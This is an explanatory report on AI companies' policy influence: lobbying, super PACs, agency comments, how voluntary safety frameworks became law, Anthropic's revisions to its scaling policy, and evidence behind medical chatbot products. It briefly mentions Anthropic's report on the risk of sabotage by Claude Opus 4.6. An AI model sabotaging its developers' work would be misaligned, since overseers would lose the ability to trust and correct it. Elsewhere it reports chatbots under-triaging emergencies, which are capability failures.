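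Anthropic reported $250,000 in lobbying spending for the last quarter of 2024, according to LegiList, and nearly eight times as much for the second quarter of 2026. It is still a minor spender by Washington standards, accounting for about 0.06% of the $5.33 billion that all organizations reported in 2025. Groups that want to restrict AI companies also pay lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which defends copyright, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did in 2025.

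Much of the companies' lobbying concerned matters other than safety rules. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, military procurement and AI in health care as well as safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure. A company may also spend more because it is in trouble with the government. Anthropic spent the first quarter in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. Despite Anthropic's record spending, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June that led the company to take models offline. The Next Web also links the rise in spending at Anthropic and OpenAI to their planned stock-market listings.

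### What a lobbying report leaves out

A lobbying report doesn't have to state which side the company took on a bill. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, which would require US chipmakers to offer their chips to American buyers first (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025)). A report that lists the act shows that Anthropic cared about the bill, but not whether it wanted the bill to pass. Companies also don't have to divide their spending by issue, so Meta's $5.9 million figure doesn't show how much went toward AI rules and how much toward child safety bills.

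Lobbying reports list the House, the Senate and individual agencies, but not which officials the lobbyists met or what documents they brought. Anthropic could truthfully have reported lobbying on "AI safety standards" while showing congressional offices its draft bill, and the public would still have needed the leak to read the bill. A chief executive who occasionally meets a senator usually doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so those meetings can go unnoticed too.

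The federal reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, a serious gap when companies hope to build national rules out of state laws. They do not cover most advertising or the funding of research. Gifts to candidates and political committees appear in separate filings.

The number of lobbyists gives some idea of a company's reach. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. That is about three for every five members of Congress. But some of them work for firms with many clients and may spend little of their time on AI.

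### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Federal law bars corporations from donating directly to candidates for Congress, but they can give to a super PAC that buys its own advertisements. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action in two donations, the second in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that promotes AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates of both parties. It relies on voluntary contributions from employees of up to $5,000 a person each year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

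News coverage often fails to distinguish companies from the people who run them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats one congressional race as a contest between the two companies. Anthropic put its own money into one side, but the other side's money came through Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity launched with other investors in August 2025. Brockman has an obvious interest in OpenAI's success, but his involvement is good evidence of what he wants and weaker evidence of the company's own policy, particularly now that OpenAI asks for mandatory federal safety rules.

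Leading the Future is a network of super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It started with more than $100 million. It wants to give AI companies more freedom to develop their products, and it targets politicians who push for rules the industry dislikes. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits of this type generally don't, so campaign filings may not show everyone who pays for the network.

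Public First Action supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Its critics suspect Anthropic is paying for rules that would hurt competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat quoted by Earle, said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors." Anthropic's June framework would exempt small companies, so any such harm would fall mainly on its large rivals.

Meta has its own committees for state elections, which aim to elect politicians who are friendly to AI development. According to the Brennan Center, it pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and one for candidates across the country. Issue One (2025) names them as Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. States are writing much of the law on frontier models, so a seat in a state legislature can matter as much to a developer as one in Congress,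 and it usually costs far less to contest.

Headline totals for this money can mislead because pledges, donations and spending are different things. The AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs by July, according to Quartz (2026). But Rogelberg, citing the publication Transformer, reports that AI-related super PACs had spent only about $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June. Groups that favor regulation had spent nearly $28 million of that, and groups that favor lighter regulation had spent $22 million. Earle reported in September that Public First Action still held most of its money in reserve.

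Some of the money in these figures supports regulation, contrary to the common complaint that all of it opposes regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made that complaint to POGO in October, though POGO itself noted that some of the companies favor more oversight. Steinhauser's contrast between the industry's political spending and public opinion is better supported. Even the committees that want regulation get much of their money from a company that the regulation would cover.

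### Why winning elections proves little

A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Incumbents usually win anyway, and AI-related committees mostly back incumbents, as Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg. If a committee supports 18 incumbents who each have a 95% chance of winning and two candidates in even races, it can expect about 18 winners out of 20 even if its money changes no votes.

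Estimating the effect of the money requires knowing how the candidates would have done without it. Forecasts made before the spending began would help, as would the results of similar candidates who received nothing. An estimate would also have to consider whether the money changed how the winners acted in office, since some may have opposed AI rules all along.

The June 23, 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district is a better test because the committees took opposite sides. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had made AI regulation central to his campaign. According to Rogelberg, groups that favor regulation spent $19 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Earle gives a lower figure of $10 million for Anthropic-affiliated groups, perhaps because it leaves out groups with other backers. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman,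 who won 39% of the vote.

Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed and Public First Action supported, lost to Lasher. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, and said on election night that he would not be "taking my cues" from either company. Leading the Future therefore did not get a member of Congress who shared its views, and the winner supports policies that Public First Action prefers.

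The spending could still have an effect elsewhere. Kovacevich argued that committees partly want to show other politicians that those who lead a push for AI regulation can expect either an attack or support. If that works, a legislator in another state might quietly drop a bill, which could not be seen in election results. But Lasher's promise is evidence that the threat does not deter everyone, at least in a heavily Democratic district.

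Voters also seem to care less about AI than the committees do. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. Advertisements about AI policy may therefore change few votes, and politicians may lose few by siding with an AI company.

Rogelberg counted 35 elections with AI money by late June and concluded that the companies had received very little in return. The count ended before the general election on November 3. Even a good record for a committee in that election should likewise be compared with how its candidates would have done without its help.

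### Comments to agencies

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment in writing, and must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Agencies also use requests for information to gather views before they propose a rule. In its comment, a company can supply data, object to a definition or suggest new wording, and anyone can usually read the comment online.

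The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" to mean the advantage companies can gain by swamping an agency with technical material. To look for it in AI policy, Tran and colleagues selected 40 dockets (files of comments on a particular proposal or request) from ten federal agencies. Each docket was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

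The dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded supplementary attachments, comments shorter than two pages and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to find the citations in each comment, and tested its accuracy on 101 hand-annotated documents. They compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length and for organizations that commented several times.

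A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows how many citations other commenters used relative to businesses, so 2 means twice as many.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 | about 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | about 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | about 1.1 (no reliable difference) |
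| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited less than every other group in this table except individuals, and they relied mostly on websites. They should have ranked near the top if companies were trying to overwhelm agencies with technical evidence through comments. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between this citation record and the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking."

Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate. A developer might therefore send a short statement of its own position and leave the detailed legal argument to its association. Counting only comments filed in the developer's name would understate the evidence that agencies receive on its behalf.

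The researchers also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, and businesses did not stand out. Just 38 organizations produced 55% of all such citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Of the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts a statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

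The researchers doubt that comments alone capture regulators, mainly because businesses' comments contain few citations. But citations are only a rough measure of information. A company can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and that description may be the most useful information in the docket. The study also groups frontier developers with all other businesses, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google behaves like the average firm.

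The study also does not measure whether comments changed any rules. It cites earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. But another study, of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that when agencies cited comments, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Alexander Love, who wrote that study, argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court. An agency may therefore discuss a company's comment at length without making any of the changes the company requested.

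### Setting the terms of debate

Companies can also influence policy by affecting which problems lawmakers notice and which solutions seem reasonable. Wei and colleagues call this agenda-setting. Of the 15 mechanisms of industry influence in their study, it was the one that their 17 experts named most often. The four most common were:

- Agenda-setting, in 15 interviews: companies emphasize some problems or arguments over others, and promote their own standards and ways of measuring AI.
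- Advocacy, in 13: companies and trade associations deal directly with policymakers.
- Academic capture, in 10: companies influence which questions researchers study or which researchers become prominent, and the researchers then influence policy.
- Information management, in 9: companies decide which information to release, withhold or present in a misleading way.

Developers can set the agenda without making false statements. When Mark Zuckerberg argues that a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead in AI, he presents safety review as a matter of national competition. A lawmaker who accepts that starting point will ask how to make the review faster, and may never ask how thorough it should be. Anthropic's framework names four serious categories of catastrophic risk, but a Congress that starts from them will spend less time on discrimination or fraud. Both arguments may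 be correct and still favor the questions the companies prefer to discuss.

Companies can reinforce an argument through other channels. A developer might publish a paper on a risk, fund academics who work on it, cite their results in a comment to an agency and send a lobbyist to explain them to congressional staff. A lawmaker who then hears the same point from a professor and a trade association may think they reached it independently. That may be true, since a researcher can accept a company's money and still reach an honest conclusion. To tell, the lawmaker would need to know who paid for the research and whether the company could influence it.

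Interviewing experts from academia, government and civil society is a good way to learn how such influence works, because some kinds of pressure would be hard to discover without asking people who work near policymakers. But the counts show how many experts mentioned a mechanism, not how strongly it affected any law. The two-person gap between 15 and 13 doesn't establish that agenda-setting matters more than lobbying. Experts may also mention agenda-setting often because the idea is so broad.

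None of the experts came from an AI company. Insiders might have defended some of this activity as ordinary public argument, or described pressures that outsiders don't see. The interviews also date from early 2024, before Leading the Future existed and before Anthropic and OpenAI were spending a million dollars a quarter on lobbying. Experts interviewed now might give more weight to campaign money.

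Researchers could test claims about agenda-setting more directly by tracing an argument or a definition from a company's publications to later speeches and bills. If lawmakers began using an unusual definition soon after a company proposed it, that would be reasonable evidence of influence. A common argument, such as the need to stay ahead of China, would be much harder to trace to a company, because many lawmakers believed it before AI companies began lobbying.

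## How does a developer's own practice become an industry norm or a law?

The published safety framework is a good example of a developer's practice that became law. No frontier developer had one before September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to write, publish and follow one. Most of the texts written between those dates are public, so readers can see what each author added or left out.

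### The first framework

In 2023 the nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige them to add safeguards. Anthropic (2023) credited METR with originating the approach when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, but Anthropic wrote the policy itself. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, described spending 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and devising its system of safety levels.

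The levels loosely follow the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at level 2, which covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet of much use to an attacker. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low degree of autonomy. Anthropic could deploy a level 3 model only if it had unusually strong security and world-class experts who attacked the model found no meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause training more powerful ones. It had not yet written the rules for level 4 but promised to do so before it reached level 3.

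Anthropic's board approved the policy and had to approve any changes, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar rules and then compete to solve safety problems, which it called a "race to the top." Amodei told the governments at the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

### Imitation and joint promises

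Once a competitor has published a framework, a company can write its own fairly easily and can look careless if it doesn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that by May 2024 OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Both kept Anthropic's basic structure, in which a dangerous capability triggers stronger safeguards, but each company chose which risks to cover and where to set the thresholds.

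Governments encouraged the imitation. Britain had already called for "responsible capability scaling" in 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the call, said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A joint promise is easier to make than a lone one because each company knows its rivals are accepting the same burden. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They promised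 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies explicitly promised a pause that Anthropic's announcement had called implicit. The commitments also included seeking input on the companies' thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. But they set no safety levels, listed no safeguards for a given danger, and allowed each company's approach to "evolve" if the company explained the change publicly. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but the text does not identify its drafters.

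Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Some of the published frameworks also left out parts of the promise. METR found that nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks, for example, had no conditions for halting development, although both companies had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

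At the earlier Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet provided access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a trade body where competitors can agree on definitions and testing methods without waiting for a government. The Forum has published a series of technical reports on safety frameworks, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites. The four companies also put money into the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research on evaluating and reducing severe risks.

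A practice that the Forum's members share can gain legal weight even if legislators never copy it into a law. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, according to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The companies that follow these practices therefore help determine what counts as consensus. It is unclear how far the Forum's reports have changed any company's framework.

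### From promise to legal duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The European Commission's AI Office organized the work and appointed independent experts to write the drafts. Developers, academics, civil society groups and national governments commented on the drafts. The companies could press for changes, but they did not have the control over the text that they had over their own frameworks.

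The code went further than most of those frameworks. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks that April. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, two months after the code appeared. The timing does not prove that the code prompted the addition, but public rules can evidently also influence company practice.

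The code also requires risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached, so a developer cannot wait until a danger arrives to define it. But each company chooses its own tiers and the safeguards for them. METR's example framework gives companies sample wording for these choices. The nonprofit had proposed the idea in 2023, and two years later it was helping companies comply with rules based on it, though it warned that it did not believe its example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

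California reached a similar requirement by another route. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to propose principles for AI policy: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It took no position on any bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report for SB 53.

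SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law makes it a legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks, which neither Anthropic's policy nor the Seoul text could do. However, the developer still chooses the thresholds, and the law does not include the Seoul promise to stop if safeguards fall short.

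Legislators have good reasons to borrow from companies' existing practices. Companies already understand the terms and have shown that they can do the work, so a bill meets less resistance. Anthropic wrote that it had endorsed SB 53 partly because the law preserved flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. But lawmakers may leave out whatever no company does yet. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early policy choices can have lasting effects on later ones, so such an omission could persist for years.

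Anthropic (2026) says that the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes such frameworks as a foundation for these rules. The vocabulary that the rules share with the frameworks supports this, but it is not enough to separate Anthropic's influence from METR's, because Anthropic took the basic idea from METR. SB 1047 had already called for a written safety protocol in 2024.

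People also moved between these projects. In January 2026, Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel that the board consults on changes to the company's policy. In August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). The California report came out seven months before he joined the trust, and he led it with two other people, so his later jobs are weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it. But Anthropic now has an executive who helped shape the thinking behind a law it must follow.

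### What happened when companies revised their own rules

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. It publishes each version and its reasons for the changes, which makes its record easier to criticize than the record of a company that explains less. The table lists some of the main changes, based on the company's update log (Anthropic (2026)), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Williams and Freund's analysis.

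| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Regular evaluations every six months instead of three; a broader exception if rivals lack equivalent safeguards | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level ahead of time | A new threshold for help with state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
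| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; security against theft by states becomes a recommendation for the whole industry | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and, in some cases, outside review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report |

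Developers loosened some of their rules after having trouble meeting them. In the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late. It reported the lapse, judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. The reason is sensible and the delay hardly matters, but Anthropic could change the deadline itself, without having to persuade a regulator.

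The change to insider security took effect the same month Anthropic first activated its level 3 protections. The company said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. This may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it became expensive to meet, and did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

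Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 made the biggest change by removing that language. Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company could not meet some of the higher security requirements. It added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

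Williams and Freund also criticize the old policy for giving Anthropic an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force the company to adopt costly safeguards or pause. Anthropic faced such a judgment on February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. This removed a commitment that was close to taking effect, although Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

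Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In a close race where even one competitor lacks such measures, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The old commitment would have mattered most in that situation, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

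Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. Anthropic had encouraged that impression by singling out the pause when it promoted the policy to the British government. The exception to the pause also grew broader. In the 2023 version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

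OpenAI wrote a similar exception into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from loosening its requirements without saying so publicly, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, and the last would be easy to meet if the other developer's safeguards were very poor.

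Voluntary norms still have some value despite these revisions. Anthropic built filters against help with biological and chemical weapons to meet its own level 3 standard, and version 3.0 kept them. Because the policy was public, outsiders also noticed the lost commitment and could demand an explanation. Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The commitments that survived were mostly ones that the company had already met and could sustain. A norm that developers can rewrite themselves gives much less assurance about future safeguards that might put them behind their competitors.

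Legal duties do not fully prevent developers from dropping voluntary commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. But Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A developer can therefore promise more in its voluntary policy than in its legal one and later withdraw the extra promises.

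### A race to the top or a way around regulation?

Supporters of the race-to-the-top argument can cite the spread of frameworks from one company to 12 in about two years, and then into law. Anthropic says some rivals adopted biological-weapons filters similar to its own. Adopting filters is better evidence than publishing a framework, because filters cost money and can annoy legitimate users. Still, rivals facing the same danger might have built them anyway.

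Yew and Judge (2025) offer a less favorable account in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that safety evaluations can help companies influence future rules. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how companies can reduce the burden of law by avoiding existing rules or influencing future ones. Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary if-then commitments. They also describe the science as too young for detailed legislation, as Anthropic did in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. Governments then concentrate on improving the science, and the voluntary commitments stay in place in the meantime.

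Yew and Judge think industry money can strengthen this effect, because research that companies fund through bodies such as the AI Safety Fund makes evaluations look more authoritative. They do not claim that the evaluations are ineffective. A test can find real dangers and still help a company argue that it needs no outside rules.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives a similar account of US policy. It argues that the government had accepted industry-centered expertise as its guide, but that large parts of the industry still fought SB 1047, a bill that covered only a narrow class of models.

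Voluntary frameworks did not prevent binding rules in California, New York or the EU, and Anthropic supported SB 53, which counts against the simplest version of this argument. But the argument could still explain the kind of rules that were adopted. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to describe their precautions and follow them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 was introduced, so the veto, rather than voluntary frameworks, may have caused the change.

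Drafts and correspondence could help settle the question. Yew and Judge's argument would be stronger if a legislature replaced a specific safety requirement with a duty to publish a framework after developers cited their own frameworks as a reason. The race-to-the-top argument would be stronger if a company adopted an expensive safeguard because a rival had done so, when no law was expected. Internal records would be the best evidence of this, though a delayed release would also help.

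Version 3.0 is another test, because companies can also copy a weaker policy. Williams and Freund hope that rivals will adopt Anthropic's risk reports and public safety goals, but fear that rivals will use the rewrite as an excuse to drop their own commitments to pause. In METR's comparison from December 2025, eight of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting development, which gives a baseline for checking whether companies drop them.

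## What do developers tell hospitals, schools, banks and government offices?

A safety framework deals with a model's dangers wherever people use it, but a hospital considering a chatbot also needs to know whether it gives good medical answers. Developers address such questions one industry at a time, although they sell much the same general-purpose models to every industry. They give the product an industry-specific name, announce well-known institutions as partners and report scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built for the field. They also explain how the product fits the field's regulations and ask regulators for changes. OpenAI did all of this for health care in the first four months of 2026.

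### The health products

On January 7, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as a support for medical care that is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." A day later, OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, and named eight institutions adopting it, including Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. The announcement is evidence that the eight are using the product, but not that they have checked it thoroughly, as a hospital executive reading the names may assume.

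OpenAI says the hospital version supports compliance with HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records. It offers hospitals the contract that HIPAA requires with companies that handle their patient data. HIPAA protects patients' data, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a chatbot's advice is correct. It also generally doesn't cover records that people upload to a consumer app. To protect those records, users depend mostly on OpenAI's promises, such as to add extra encryption and not to train its main models on health conversations.

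Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on January 11. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* that the company timed the launch for the start of the industry's J.P. Morgan conference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare one week after OpenAI's hospital push*, the product gives hospitals and insurers access to Medicare databases, diagnosis codes and more than 35 million medical publications. It also has templates for reviewing requests for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Paying US subscribers can connect their own records, which Anthropic says it will not use for training.

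Both companies encourage patients to consult a chatbot about their care and encourage hospitals to provide one to their staff. To support this, OpenAI reports in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, and that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours. These figures are good evidence that people want help when clinics are closed, but not that the help improves their health.

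### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main evidence of quality is HealthBench, a benchmark it published in 2025 and built with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader checks that reply against criteria physicians wrote for the conversation. The reply gains points for good features and loses points for harmful ones. Its score is its point total divided by the maximum it could have earned.

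Suppose a reply to someone with chest pain can earn 10 points for urging emergency care and 20 for other useful content. A reply that gets everything right except the emergency advice would score 67%, even though the person could die without that advice. Such failures can be hard to see in an average over thousands of conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that HealthBench scores fell by a third when researchers looked at worst-case performance.

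The grader is GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. It agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, which is a modest standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30% for whether a reply sought enough context. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, so clearer test cases might reduce it.

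The choice of grader also affects the score. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a Google model, Gemma, to grade an OpenAI model's replies. Gemma scored them 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on one part of HealthBench and higher on others. A hospital therefore can't compare two vendors' scores unless the same model graded both.

Outsiders could find these problems because OpenAI published HealthBench. But OpenAI says that feedback from its physician network has directly influenced how it trains its models, so higher scores may partly reflect training toward the preferences of the doctors who helped build the test. If those preferences are sound, patients still benefit, but a test built by other doctors would be better evidence.

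### What happens when the public uses a chatbot

HealthBench gives the model a finished conversation, so it can't measure whether a real person would leave out a symptom or ignore good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Each participant read a description of an illness and imagined having it at home. They had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose one of five levels of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

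When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

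The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message omitted important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their answers. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

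Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients, a cheaper substitute for human participants, predicted these failures. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did.

The trial ran in late 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which could reduce the main problem. No comparable randomized trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how much they have improved in practice. Participants also had to imagine their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs differently.

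### Outside tests of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product within days of its launch. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race, sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health, which then ran on a small model called GPT-5-mini, had to choose one of four options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers collected 960 responses.

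ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. Those responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so they don't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, though news reports could easily say so. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, it never made this error. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 17%. Neither percentage estimates the risk to a typical user, because the researchers chose the cases.

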